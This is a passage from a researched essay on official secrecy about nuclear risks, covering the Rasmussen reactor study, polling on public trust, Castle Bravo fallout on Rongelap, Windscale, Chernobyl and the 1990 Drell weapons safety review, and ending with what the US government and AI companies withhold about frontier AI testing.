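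Wellock illustrates the method with a parachute jump, in which the jumper dies only if both the main and the reserve parachute fail. Suppose that the main one fails once in 1,000 jumps and the reserve once in 100 (the numbers are invented). If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, the chance of both is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

Now suppose that once in 10,000 jumps a single packing mistake ruins both parachutes. The chance of death rises to about

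1/100,000 + 1/10,000 = 11/100,000,

which is eleven times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a reactor, it could be a maintenance error that disables two pumps at once, and an analyst who overlooked it would make the plant look much safer than it was.

Nearly 60 experts worked on the study, which cost several million dollars. They analysed two reactors in detail and applied the results to a hypothetical 100. The commission published their draft in August 1974. The experts had found that most accidents would do less harm than many people feared, but that a serious accident was far more likely than Rasmussen had guessed. They put the chance at one in 17,000 a year for each reactor, about 60 times the one in a million that officials usually assumed. With 100 reactors running, there would be one such accident every 170 years on average.

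The team also found that the greatest risks came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. Designers and regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which turned out to be a smaller risk.

### Rejection and recovery

Few people noticed those findings at first, because the argument was about the executive summary. Ramey had wanted a section comparing reactors with everyday dangers, and it grew into a summary that compared nuclear accidents with air crashes, hurricanes and meteors. Ray, by then the commission's chairman, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. These comparisons were misleading even if the estimates were roughly right, because poker odds can be calculated and there are good records of air crashes, while Rasmussen's figures depended on thin data and a good deal of judgement.

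The NRC published the final version of the study in October 1975. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that it probably understated the likelihood of accidents and the harm they would do. In March 1977 Representative Morris Udall told the NRC that many people thought the study gave a "misleading impression" of certainty, and asked it to have independent experts write a new summary. Instead, the NRC appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Hal Lewis, to review the study.

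Lewis's group reported in September 1978. They strongly endorsed the method and thought it had made the study of reactor safety "more rational". But they found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error, and made unrealistic assumptions about how well people near a plant would evacuate. They also criticised some of the statistics and the lack of proper peer review, and said that the summary of Rasmussen's report described it poorly.

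In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It still thought the study contained important insights. The *New York Times* headline, "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", made the rejection sound more complete than it was.

Two months later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut it back to a trickle. About half the core melted, but people outside the plant received no significant dose of radiation.

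It was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had warned about. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) describes Rasmussen's study as "rescued by a major reactor accident". Robert Budnitz, who had served on Lewis's panel, said in 2015 that Rasmussen's team had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". One accident could not confirm the frequencies, but it was good evidence that the team had studied the right kinds of accident. The NRC later made the study's method part of its regulation of reactors.

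### Why Congress split the commission

The study did not stop Congress from abolishing the commission. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, two months after the draft came out. Congress gave the licensing and safety work to the NRC, and the weapons programme and reactor development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration. The NRC opened in January 1975. Its members made the final decisions on safety and, unlike the old commission, did not have to promote the industry they regulated.

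The form of the split came from suggestions, made since the 1950s, that separate agencies should handle promotion and safety. By the early 1970s one critic was comparing the commission to a fox guarding a henhouse. Bartel attributes the abolition to the conflict between these two duties, but the commission had had both for twenty years, so the conflict cannot explain why Congress acted in 1974.

The energy crisis explains the timing better. After Arab states cut off oil exports to the United States in 1973, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, presumably faster, so that companies could build them sooner. Antinuclear groups also wanted a separate regulator, but because they thought the commission was too eager to approve reactors. Walker and Wellock write that the idea gained support as both industry concerns and antinuclear feeling grew.

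The commission had also lost much of its protection in Congress. Until 1970 no other committee challenged the Joint Committee's control over nuclear matters. Then new environmental laws gave other committees and the new Environmental Protection Agency reasons to get involved. The White House and members of Congress proposed merging the commission into a larger energy agency. By early 1972 even some members of the Joint Committee were interested in breaking up the commission.

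The commission's poor reputation made it harder to defend. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that its narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". The following year it had to give up a plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine after the state's geologist and other scientists challenged the site. It had also quarrelled with critics about low doses of radiation and the warm water that plants discharged into rivers. James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg as chairman in 1971, tried to repair the damage by telling the industry that the commission would no longer fight its political battles. These disputes were mostly about the commission's judgement and its closeness to the industry, and secrecy played little part in them.

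There is little evidence that the release of the accident study contributed to the commission's end. Proposals to break up the commission predated the release, and the *New York Times* article appeared a month after Ford signed the law. In their joint history, Walker and Wellock do not mention the release when they explain the split. Wellock mentions it in his own history, but as a reason the commissioners agreed to Rasmussen's study. The disclosure may have made some members of Congress less willing to defend the agency, though neither history reports that it changed anyone's vote.

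The hidden cooling tests probably did more damage. They led to a year and a half of hostile hearings, and soon after the hearings began, members of the Joint Committee started talking about breaking up the commission.

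## Did the secrecy cause the public's distrust?

The members of Congress who wanted to break up the commission followed nuclear policy far more closely than most Americans did. Public support for nuclear power barely moved in polls between May 1971, when the *Washington Post* reported the failed cooling tests, and November 1974, when the *New York Times* reported why officials had suppressed the accident study. This suggests that the exposure of the commission's secrecy did not turn the general public against nuclear power. It is harder to tell whether people stopped trusting the commission, because someone can distrust a regulator and still support nuclear power.

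### Support before Three Mile Island

There is little polling from the early years. Pacific Northwest Laboratory's *Understanding Public Perspectives on Nuclear Energy* (1978), a review of more than 100 surveys, starts with one by the Sindlinger Company in 1960. About a third of the people Sindlinger questioned favoured nuclear power because they expected cheaper electricity. This group was a slight majority of nuclear power's supporters, so total support was probably a little over 60%. By then the public had heard years of argument about fallout, and WASH-740 had been out for three years.

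The most useful figures for the years of the disclosures come from *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981), which traced one question through surveys that three research firms carried out for the same sponsor. The firms asked people whether a nuclear plant would be all right with them if a new power plant had to be built in their area. In 1971, 57% accepted a nuclear plant and 25% opposed it. In 1975, after the cooling hearings, the release of the accident drafts and the newspaper report on them, 55% accepted it and 32% opposed it.

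National polls usually covered 1,000 to 1,500 people, so a change of two points could easily be chance. The seven-point rise in opposition was probably too large to be chance, and the disclosures may have contributed to it. But the larger change came later, when acceptance fell to 43% by August 1978, more than three years after the commission was abolished.

Two other firms, Harris and Cambridge Reports, asked whether the United States should build more nuclear plants. From 1975 to early 1979, Cambridge found an average of 51% in favour and 30% opposed, and Harris found 57% and 26%. Rankin and colleagues tested both series and found no trend before the Three Mile Island accident. Harris did some of this polling for Ebasco Services, an engineering company that built power plants, but Cambridge's results followed much the same pattern.

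Neither series goes back far enough to compare opinion before and after the first disclosures. The 1978 review partly fills that gap. It compared support in 1975 and 1976 with support in all the earlier surveys it had collected, and found no statistically significant difference.

People did become more worried about safety. In Harris polls, the share who said nuclear plants were "not so safe" or dangerous rose from 18% in 1975 to 28% in October 1978. Almost all the new doubters seem to have come from the undecided, because the share who thought the plants very or somewhat safe stayed at 64%.

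### The accident and the years since

Support for building more nuclear plants fell abruptly after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Just before the accident, Cambridge found 50% in favour and 32% opposed. Within about two months, the figures were 39% and 44%. Some of the lost support returned, and from the accident to mid-1981 supporters led by an average of 45% to 40%. Even after the accident, fewer than one person in five wanted to close the existing plants permanently.

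Opposition to new nuclear plants grew strongly in the early 1980s, according to Eugene Rosa, a Washington State University researcher who analysed 26 years of polls (IEEE Spectrum, *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*). In a 2001 article for Physics and Society, a newsletter for physicists, Rosa wrote that the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine turned a large majority against nuclear power.

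Support is now much higher. Gallup (2019) found Americans evenly split on nuclear energy, with 49% in favour and 49% against. The *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) reported 72% in favour, and Bisconti Research (2026) reported 77% a year later. These polls asked about using nuclear energy to provide electricity, which is easier to accept than a reactor nearby, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones on local plants.

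| Date | What people were judging | In favour | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | A nuclear plant in their area | 57% | 25% | Rankin and colleagues |
| 1975 | A nuclear plant in their area | 55% | 32% | Rankin and colleagues |
| 1978 | A nuclear plant in their area | 43% | 41% | Rankin and colleagues |
| 1980 | A nuclear plant in their area | 28% | 63% | Rankin and colleagues |
| 1975 to early 1979 (average) | More nuclear plants in the country | 51% | 30% | Rankin and colleagues |
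| Mid-1979 to mid-1981 (average) | More nuclear plants in the country | 45% | 40% | Rankin and colleagues |
| 2019 | Use of nuclear energy | 49% | 49% | Gallup |
| 2026 | Use of nuclear energy | 77% | 23% | Bisconti Research |

### Confidence in the regulators

The figures on trust start too late to test the effect of the disclosures. In 1977, 58% of Americans agreed that they were confident the government would ensure nuclear plants were built safely. The share was 54% in 1978, 47% a few months after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and 42% in June 1980. By 1980, only 32% thought the government did a good job of checking on safety. Supporters of new plants still outnumbered opponents, so many people apparently wanted reactors even though they doubted that the government checked their safety well.

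The accident hurt the reputation of the regulator, the NRC, less than that of the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison. In one poll cited in Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, 44% of Americans rated the NRC's handling of the accident positively and 41% negatively. Majorities consistently accused Metropolitan Edison of concealing the danger from the public. The NRC's standing later recovered, and in a 2023 survey described in Bisconti Research's *Who Does the Public Trust on Nuclear Energy?* it was among the more credible sources of information about nuclear energy.

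Trust did affect support, though less than some other beliefs. Rankin and colleagues used multiple regression on the 1980 survey to find which beliefs best predicted whether someone would accept a nuclear plant within five miles. This method gives each belief a weight for how closely it goes with acceptance when the others are held constant. Worry about plant safety had a weight of 0.28, and the belief that America needed nuclear power to escape dependence on Arab oil had 0.22. The two measures of trust in the government had lower weights, with 0.13 for thinking that it checked safety well and 0.11 for confidence that it would get plants built safely.

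These weights may understate the importance of trust. People who doubt the inspectors have good reason to worry about the plants, and the calculation counts that worry under safety rather than trust.

### How people react to concealment

Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks, argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to build. He gave 103 college students a list of 45 invented news events about a nuclear plant and asked whether each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much. The students rated each event as though it were the only one, according to the archived record of the data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic 1998).

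Bad news lowered the students' trust far more than good news raised it. The only event that raised it substantially was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. Reassuring facts about the plant raised trust much less.

Later work limits this finding. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply. People's reactions to news depended on whether it was good or bad, but also on how much they had trusted the industry beforehand. Someone who trusted the commission in 1973 might therefore have dismissed the accident drafts, while a critic would have taken them as confirmation. That would help explain why the release had so little effect on national polls.

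Slovic did not compare a hazard that managers disclosed with the same hazard when they hid it. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993) comes closer, with three experiments on New Jersey residents. In the first, 86 people read news stories about leaking barrels, all with the same facts about the chemicals. Some read about a state agency that shared what it knew and admitted a small risk. Others read that the agency had found the barrels two years earlier and said nothing until a councilwoman told reporters. In that version, the agency's spokesman also gave information grudgingly and belittled people's concern.

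Readers trusted the secretive agency much less than the open one. On a scale from 1 (very trustworthy) to 4 (not trustworthy at all), they gave it an average rating of 3.26, compared with 2.48 for the open agency. The share who said they would be angry was also higher, at 85% compared with 43%. But they rated the risk from the barrels only slightly higher, at an average of 4.59 compared with 4.18 on a six-point scale, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

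The second experiment, with 156 people, had a much larger effect, raising perceived risk from 2.65 to 4.96. But its two stories also differed much more. In one, the spokesman handed out a list of the chemicals, and in the other, he refused to name them because residents "probably wouldn't understand them anyway". That story also described a furious crowd, which may have alarmed readers as much as the secrecy did.

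In the third, 595 people read about a chemical spill. When the story included an unhelpful agency and angry neighbours, readers rated the risk higher by only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). In another version, the spill was about 100,000 times as hazardous, counting how poisonous the chemical was, how much of it reached people and how many people were exposed. Readers rated that spill only slightly more serious.

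The stories were invented and took a few minutes to read, and the experimenters suspected that a real dispute lasting years would have stronger effects. Still, the first experiment resembles the accident study quite closely. In that experiment, concealment damaged trust in the agency much more than it increased fear of the hazard. The Atomic Energy Commission could have lost its credibility in the same way without the public turning against reactors.

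### Other reasons for distrust

Fear of radiation did not depend on discovering that officials had hidden anything. In 1960, 54% of people who opposed nuclear power volunteered a danger as their reason, and in 1973, 56% did. Many people also held a false belief about reactors that no secret document contained. In January 1980, 52% of Americans thought that an accident at a power reactor could produce a mushroom cloud, but a power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb. The commission's handling of fallout may have deepened the fear of radiation, although the bombs alone gave people enough reason to be afraid.

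Some opponents disagreed with the commission about how much energy the country should use. In 1973 and 1974, about 60% of nuclear supporters wanted to build enough power plants to meet demand for electricity, compared with 38% of opponents. About half of opponents preferred to cut consumption. Pacific Northwest Laboratory concluded that technical information might do little to settle such a dispute. More candour about accidents would not have settled it either.

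Environmental groups also had grievances that involved no secrets. In 1971 a court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the commission had made a mockery of a new environmental law. The case concerned rules that the commission had adopted openly. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8* recounts that Schlesinger, the commission's new chairman, decided not to appeal and promised to revise the rules.

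Americans were losing faith in their government generally. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running university survey, about three-quarters of people in 1964 trusted the government in Washington to do what was right at least most of the time. By 1974, after the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, little more than a third did. The nuclear figures fit this wider decline. Between 1977 and 1980, confidence in the engineers and scientists who designed the plants fell from 64% to 54%, although they had not run the commission. Confidence in the government fell more, by 16 points, so something more specific than the national mood was probably involved. The accident is the most likely cause, since most of the 16-point fall came after it.

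*Nuclear Cognition* (2022) argues that long-term swings in support for nuclear power follow people's sense that energy is scarce rather than their fear of nuclear risks, and that politicians and other leaders have shaped the public's divisions. It also finds that perceived benefits predict a person's opinion better than perceived risks do. In both reviews of the surveys from the 1970s and 1980, however, safety was the best predictor, with cheap electricity or independence from foreign oil close behind.

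Cost also mattered, because the share of Americans who expected nuclear electricity to be cheaper than other electricity fell from 46% in 1978 to 34% in 1980, which weakened one of the main reasons people gave for supporting nuclear power.

Secrecy may still have had an indirect effect, by making people more willing to believe the worst when the accident happened. Some commentators made this connection. *Nuclear Power*, an essay on Three Mile Island, cites the *New York Times* columnist Tom Wicker on the government's history of "mendacity about atomic energy". Such an effect is plausible, given the finding that earlier trust affects how people take new information. But nobody measured trust in the commission before and after its secrets came out, so the polls cannot show how large the effect was.

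### The price of publishing WASH-740

The officials who withheld the accident study in 1965 could point out that openness had hurt them before. Critics had quoted WASH-740 for years, usually without its careful qualifications, and Time considered it their most damaging argument. The 1965 figures were worse, and the commission still could not give a convincing probability for such an accident, so it had reason to expect that critics would use the new study in the same way.

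This is the best argument for what the officials did, but the polls limit it, as they limit the case against secrecy. By 1975, WASH-740 had been public for eighteen years and its update for two, yet a Harris poll reported by Time found 63% of Americans in favour of more nuclear plants. The report had given opponents arguments for hearings and campaigns and had probably persuaded some people, but it had not turned the majority against nuclear power.

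Officials may also have overestimated how strongly the public would react to the larger numbers. In the spill experiment, readers hardly responded to a 100,000-fold increase in the hazard. The comparison is loose, because 45,000 deaths is a more vivid figure than an estimate of a chemical's toxicity. But people who were unmoved by WASH-740's estimate of 3,400 deaths would not necessarily have panicked at a higher number.

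The delay had some value for the industry. Utilities kept ordering reactors while the drafts remained unpublished in the commission's files, and by 1975 the country had 55 nuclear plants in operation. If publication in 1965 would have deterred even a few buyers, the officials got some of what they wanted by waiting.

The delay hurt the commission itself. Critics got the damaging figures in 1973 anyway, along with evidence that officials had hidden them and misled people who asked. Because Brookhaven had never finished its report, the commission had no published explanation to offer for the figure of 45,000 deaths. A year later it asked the public to accept Rasmussen's more reassuring estimates. Most readers could not check his calculations, so they had to decide whether to trust the agency that had withheld the previous ones.

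## Did the secrecy make anyone less safe?

Secrecy can damage public trust without physically harming anyone, and it can cause physical harm even if the secret never comes out. A hidden hazard might have caused the same injuries if it had been public, so secrecy made people less safe only if someone who lacked the information could have used it to prevent or reduce an injury.

### What the planners of Bravo knew

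The men who planned Bravo expected little fallout on the inhabited atolls because they had found so little after Mike, the hydrogen bomb test of November 1952. Merril Eisenbud of the Atomic Energy Commission's health and safety laboratory had helped look for it, and in a 1994 letter to Congress he recalled flying over 20 islands at 200 feet the day after the explosion and finding less than 0.3 milliroentgens an hour at every one. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, report that scientists could account for only about 5% of Mike's debris.

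The rest of the debris had either fallen into the ocean, where hardly anyone was measuring, or stayed in the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above the weather, where fine dust can float for months. Several officers preferred the second explanation. In an interview for the Department of Energy's *Oral Histories*, Eisenbud recalled that some people thought the debris had blown into outer space. In December 1953, less than three months before Bravo, scientists at a meeting he attended concluded that the apparent absence of Mike's fallout proved nothing, because nobody had taken a measurement that could have detected it.

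The military task force that ran the tests did not rely completely on the stratosphere. Its weather officer, Elbert Pate, wanted to give less weight to the wind, but his superiors kept the existing rule. The forecasters also doubled the area they treated as dangerous. But they assumed the harmful particles would come from a column 15 miles wide. Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles and dropped coarse grains of coral from the stratosphere within hours. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, a danger zone about 40 miles wider on every side would have included both Rongelap and Rongerik.

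In a secret report in November 1953, an Air Force officer, Norair Lulejian, had warned that a ten-megaton bomb exploded on the ground might spread lethal fallout 30 to 50 miles downwind. The Air Force printed 45 copies. Eisenbud later told Congress that someone recalled his copy within days. Kunkle and Ristvet dispute that anyone recalled the report. They say Eisenbud was not on the distribution list and had probably borrowed a copy that he had to return.

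Whichever of them is right, the warning reached the people in charge. The task force's scientific director, Alvin Graves, received the report on 4 December, and his forecasters used Lulejian's method. Lulejian's figures would not have saved Rongelap, which was about 110 miles from the explosion. Outside scientists might have noticed how weak the evidence from Mike was if they had seen it, but the scientists at the December meeting had noticed too, and the test still went ahead.

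Accounts of the evacuation plans differ in a similar way. Pierce (2024), in *It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*, quotes Eisenbud's recollection that the commission recommended having the means to evacuate people and the military refused, "on the basis that it wasn't necessary". Kunkle and Ristvet blame the Pacific command rather than the task force. In December 1953, General Clarkson had told that command there was a "remote possibility" that dangerous fallout would reach the populated atolls. It still refused to provide ships or aircraft for an evacuation, so Clarkson's staff planned to use their own destroyers, which could each carry about 150 people. The officers who refused knew about the risk, but they had a tight budget and thought the danger was small.

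### The first days under the ash

The islanders had no such warning. After the explosion, officers kept the crews of the task force's ships below deck, while children on Rongelap played with the falling flakes. Lijon Eknilang, who turned eight that day, told Newsday that her people kept drinking the water after it changed colour. Officials could have told the islanders beforehand, in a few sentences, to get under cover, wash off any ash and leave open water alone, without revealing anything about the bomb's design. According to the National Security Archive, the islanders petitioned the United Nations that April and asked for safety instruction if the tests had to continue.

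The rescue was slow mainly because of confusion. A radiation meter on Rongerik went off its scale on the afternoon of 1 March, and the weathermen there radioed the task force. Officers discounted the message because an untrained man had read the meter and a search aircraft had found nothing in the area. A second aircraft confirmed the contamination about four hours later, but the officers didn't realise that they had to evacuate the atolls until a trained monitor reached Rongerik at noon the next day.

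The clearest lasting injury was to the thyroid gland, where radioactive iodine collects. In August 1965, doctors examined the 82 people who had been on Rongelap and Ailinginae during the fallout. English (1965), one of the commission's managers, told the Joint Committee that eleven of them had definite thyroid abnormalities and that five more were doubtful cases. No one in the comparison group had thyroid nodules (lumps).

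That comparison helps to date the injuries. The comparison group had been away from Rongelap in March 1954 but had lived there since 1957, eating the same food as the exposed islanders. Iodine-131, the best-known radioactive form of iodine, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so practically none of Bravo's was left by 1957. The exposed islanders had therefore taken in the damaging iodine during the first days, not after they went home.

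Kunkle and Ristvet reanalysed a survey of 2,273 islanders that other doctors carried out about thirty years after the test. Among the people of Rongelap, 37% had thyroid nodules that a doctor could feel, compared with about 6% on other atolls, which is normal for American adults. Kunkle and Ristvet attribute roughly 25 of the survey's 142 cases to fallout, 14 of them at Rongelap. The estimate is rough because it uses radiation from outside the body as a stand-in for the iodine that people swallowed. Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007), in *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, screened 3,709 islanders born before Bravo and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers, but that count alone does not show how many the fallout caused.

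The islanders took in some of the iodine through food and water in the two days before the ships came. Advice on what to eat and drink would have reduced that amount, though nobody can say how many people it would have spared.

A prompt public warning might also have helped the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, who sailed home for two weeks with the ash on board. By noon on 2 March, about 29 hours after the explosion, the task force knew that dangerous fallout had come down far to the east. The commission did not mention radioactivity in public until 11 March. If the radiation weakened at the rate that the Tokyo chemists measured, the share of the crew's dose that came after hour 29 was

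(29^−0.37 − 318^−0.37) / (6^−0.37 − 318^−0.37) ≈ 0.43.

A radio warning to all ships could therefore have spared the men up to 43% of their external dose, if they had understood it and washed off all the ash. The task force did not know the boat was there, which was a reason to warn every ship. The later refusal to tell the Japanese doctors what was in the ash probably did less physical harm, because the men had received most of their dose by then.

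Eisenbud complained that nobody held an inquiry into Bravo, and that forty years passed before anyone officially asked him what he knew. Even without a public inquiry, the task force's scientists traced the fallout to the top of the cloud within a week, and the Pacific command enlarged the danger zone tenfold, to 570,000 square miles. On 9 April the task force told the commission that the winds had differed little from the forecast. Strauss's story of a shift in the wind misled the public, but not the people who planned the next explosions. The *March 1957 Medical Survey of Rongelap and Utirik People* still repeated it.

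### The return to Rongelap

Soon after the accident, Eugene Cronkite and Victor Bond, two of the military doctors who had examined the islanders, advised that the people of Rongelap avoid any more radiation from tests for at least twelve years. In May 1955, an American official judged that the atoll would not be completely safe for another year. In June 1957, the commission let about 250 people return, including many who had been elsewhere during the fallout. Officials explained in *Radioactive Contamination of Certain Areas in the Pacific Ocean from Nuclear Tests* that the contamination had decreased since 1954.

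The commission's staff expected the islanders to receive less than the public limit of 0.5 roentgen a year from sources outside the body, but they paid too little attention to food. Two years earlier, University of Washington scientists had found that radioactivity in Rongelap's edible plants exceeded the accepted limit. By March 1958, nine months after the return, the islanders' strontium-90 levels had risen tenfold and their caesium-137 levels a hundredfold. In a later compensation claim, their representatives put the yearly dose at 2,360 millirems, more than four times the recommended limit.

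The doctors who followed the islanders' health now worked for Brookhaven National Laboratory, under Robert Conard. According to Newsday, neither they nor any official told the returning families how contaminated the atoll was. For years the doctors also withheld urine test results that showed plutonium in some people's bodies. In a confidential 1957 memorandum, Conard wrote that the islanders' presence would "afford most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings".

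Remarks like this helped persuade many islanders that they had been part of an experiment from the start. The Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Staff Comments on Allegations of Congressman Balos* responded to a Micronesian politician's charge that the United States had "knowingly and consciously" exposed the islanders. The evidence is against that charge. Kunkle and Ristvet found no medical research in the plans for the Castle tests, and the study of the islanders began a week after the explosion. In 1995 a federal advisory committee, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Marshall Islands Program*, found no evidence that research motivated the exposures, either in 1954 or after the islanders returned.

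A tribunal that the United States and the Marshall Islands had set up to assess damage from the tests judged the doctors more harshly. In 2007 it accepted testimony that they had put research ahead of medical care, and it awarded the people of Rongelap about $1 billion, mostly for lost land and restoration. Conard's defenders reply that the islanders longed to go home and that he expected no lasting danger to their health. That may be so, but the islanders could not weigh the risk themselves. If they had known about it, they could have stayed away longer or insisted on imported food. The population was too small for any survey to detect a moderate rise in cancer, so the harm was an added risk rather than a known number of illnesses.

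The islanders left Rongelap in 1985, with help from the environmental group Greenpeace, because they no longer believed the government's assurances. They did not tell the Brookhaven doctors beforehand. Ten years earlier, Rongelap's magistrate had written to Conard that "we often wonder about your humanity". Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that campaigners may have frightened island communities into leaving needlessly, and cite a 1994 scientific panel that found no health risk from the remaining contamination. If they are right, the distrust itself did harm, because people gave up their homes rather than rely on doctors who had kept things from them.

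The commission also hid risks from workers at its own bomb plants. The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* reports what a Senate committee's staff found in previously secret papers, mainly from 1947 to 1954. In 1948, two plants at Hanford in Washington State were releasing about 7.4 billion radioactive particles a month through corroded ducts, and a health official there thought the "critical hazard" was breathing them in. That December, the manager at Oak Ridge proposed telling departing workers if they had exceeded the daily radiation limits, and giving them medical help if they later fell ill. The commission's advisers rejected the idea and recommended telling the workers how carefully the commission protected them. Workers who knew the risks could have asked for masks, left sooner or seen a doctor.

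### What the accident study might have changed

The 1964–65 update is harder to judge, because publishing it would not clearly have prevented any later accident. Walker thinks reactor engineers lost no vital insight when the commission withheld it. This view is reasonable, because the study did not show how to keep the safeguards working, and the officials who could demand safer reactors already knew its results.

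Publication could still have let residents, city officials and independent engineers challenge their judgement by asking for proof that the engineered safeguards worked, above all where a company wanted to build near a city. There was little proof that emergency cooling worked, and a public argument in 1965 might have made it harder for the commission to take money from the test reactor in Idaho. The argument instead began in 1971, after utilities had ordered dozens of large plants.

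It is unclear how much safety was lost in those six years. Under the 1971 cooling rules, only a few plants faced power cuts, and those were small, which suggests that an earlier dispute might also have led to modest changes. Even without the study, no utility built a large reactor in the middle of an American city.

The delay may have done more harm by postponing better research. Requests for the update eventually pushed the commission towards Rasmussen's study, with its warnings about small leaks and human error. If such work had started in 1965, operators might have learned to recognise a small leak long before the accident at Three Mile Island. But the analysts of 1965 had too little data to produce a useful probability. Publication also did not guarantee that anyone would act, since Rasmussen's findings had been public for more than four years when the accident happened.

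### Windscale and Chernobyl

Secrecy did the most physical harm when it kept people from protecting themselves, as it did the islanders and the Hanford workers. It made much less difference when the people who could remove the danger already knew about it. Reactor accidents in Britain and the Soviet Union show the same difference.

On 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, found a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. The physicist William Penney led an inquiry and reported within weeks that the operators had poor instruments and no proper manual for the procedure that started the fire. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again and feared the report would damage Britain's reputation, so he published only a shortened account. The full report stayed closed until 1988. The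 secrecy misled the public about how well the authorities had run the plant, but it probably injured few people, if any. Officials openly banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland, the engineers responsible had Penney's findings, and neither Windscale reactor ran again.

The operators at Chernobyl had not been told about a flaw in how their reactor shut down. The Soviet reactor's control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. If operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods, pushing them back in to shut the reactor down could briefly raise the power instead. Specialists saw this effect at another plant in 1983, and the designers discussed remedies but did not carry them out in time. On 26 April 1986, the Chernobyl operators pressed the emergency shutdown button with nearly all the rods withdrawn, and the reactor exploded.

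Soviet officials at first blamed the Chernobyl operators, and an international group of nuclear safety experts largely accepted their account. The group's 1992 report, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to explain its dangers to the operators. The operators had broken rules and made serious mistakes, but nobody had told them that one of those rules, on the minimum number of control rods to keep in the core, protected them from an explosion. Soviet secrecy was only part of the reason they weren't told, since the designers also thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. The operators could have stopped the test they were running that night, so the missing information could have saved lives.

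### The weapons safety review of 1990

A review of American nuclear weapons shows that experts can find dangerous faults without making the details public. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to examine the arsenal's safety. Sidney Drell of Stanford University led the panel. The other members were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. All three had the clearances they needed to see how the weapons worked and judge whether a fire or a crash could set one off.

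In its report that December, the panel warned that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads than experts had believed. New computers could simulate an accident in three dimensions, and the results were worse than those of the older, simpler calculations. The panel was also concerned about the Trident II submarine missile, whose warheads surrounded a rocket motor filled with fuel that could detonate. Publishing the exact weaknesses might have helped a saboteur or another country's designers, and it would not have enabled ordinary citizens to repair a warhead. The panel was able to tell everything to those who could fix the problems: the laboratories, the armed forces and Congress.

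Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the weapons' electrical parts, had security clearances but still made slow progress in getting hazards fixed. Since the 1970s they had been pressing the Air Force to replace or modify older weapons, including a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. In the spring of 1990, the heads of the weapons laboratories took their concerns to Congress, and the *Washington Post* reported that the Army was secretly repairing nuclear artillery shells because of a safety defect. In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the short-range missiles off the alert bombers, six months before Drell's panel reported.

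The panel had advantages the Sandia engineers lacked. Its members did not work for the services whose weapons they were judging, and they reported to a committee with power over those services' budgets. They also published an unclassified version of their findings, so that people without clearances could read the panel's recommendations and ask whether the government had followed them.

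## What is now kept from the public about the risks of frontier AI?

Frontier AI has no single settled arrangement like that of Drell's panel, which published its conclusions but not the sensitive details. The U.S. government classifies some information about the risks and also withholds some unclassified information. AI companies largely decide for themselves what to publish about models they have not released. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

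| Information | Who keeps it from the public | Classified? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the threshold for federal review | US government | Yes |
| The federal framework for reviewing models before release (unpublished as of mid-October) | US government | No |
| Which models officials have reportedly rejected or pulled back, and why | US government | Not known |
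| How and when researchers testing AI models found weaknesses in encryption | Anthropic and OpenAI, after consulting the government | Not known |
| Nuclear weapons information behind the government's tests of AI models | US government | Yes |
| What unreleased models can do, and how well companies guard them | AI companies | Generally not |

### The unpublished testing framework

President Donald Trump set up the federal reviews on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, decides which models qualify. Officials may share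 the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. A company might let its partners use a model for weeks before offering it to the public, so officials could see the model much earlier than 30 days before its public release. Semafor, a news outlet, describes the period simply as 30 days before release.

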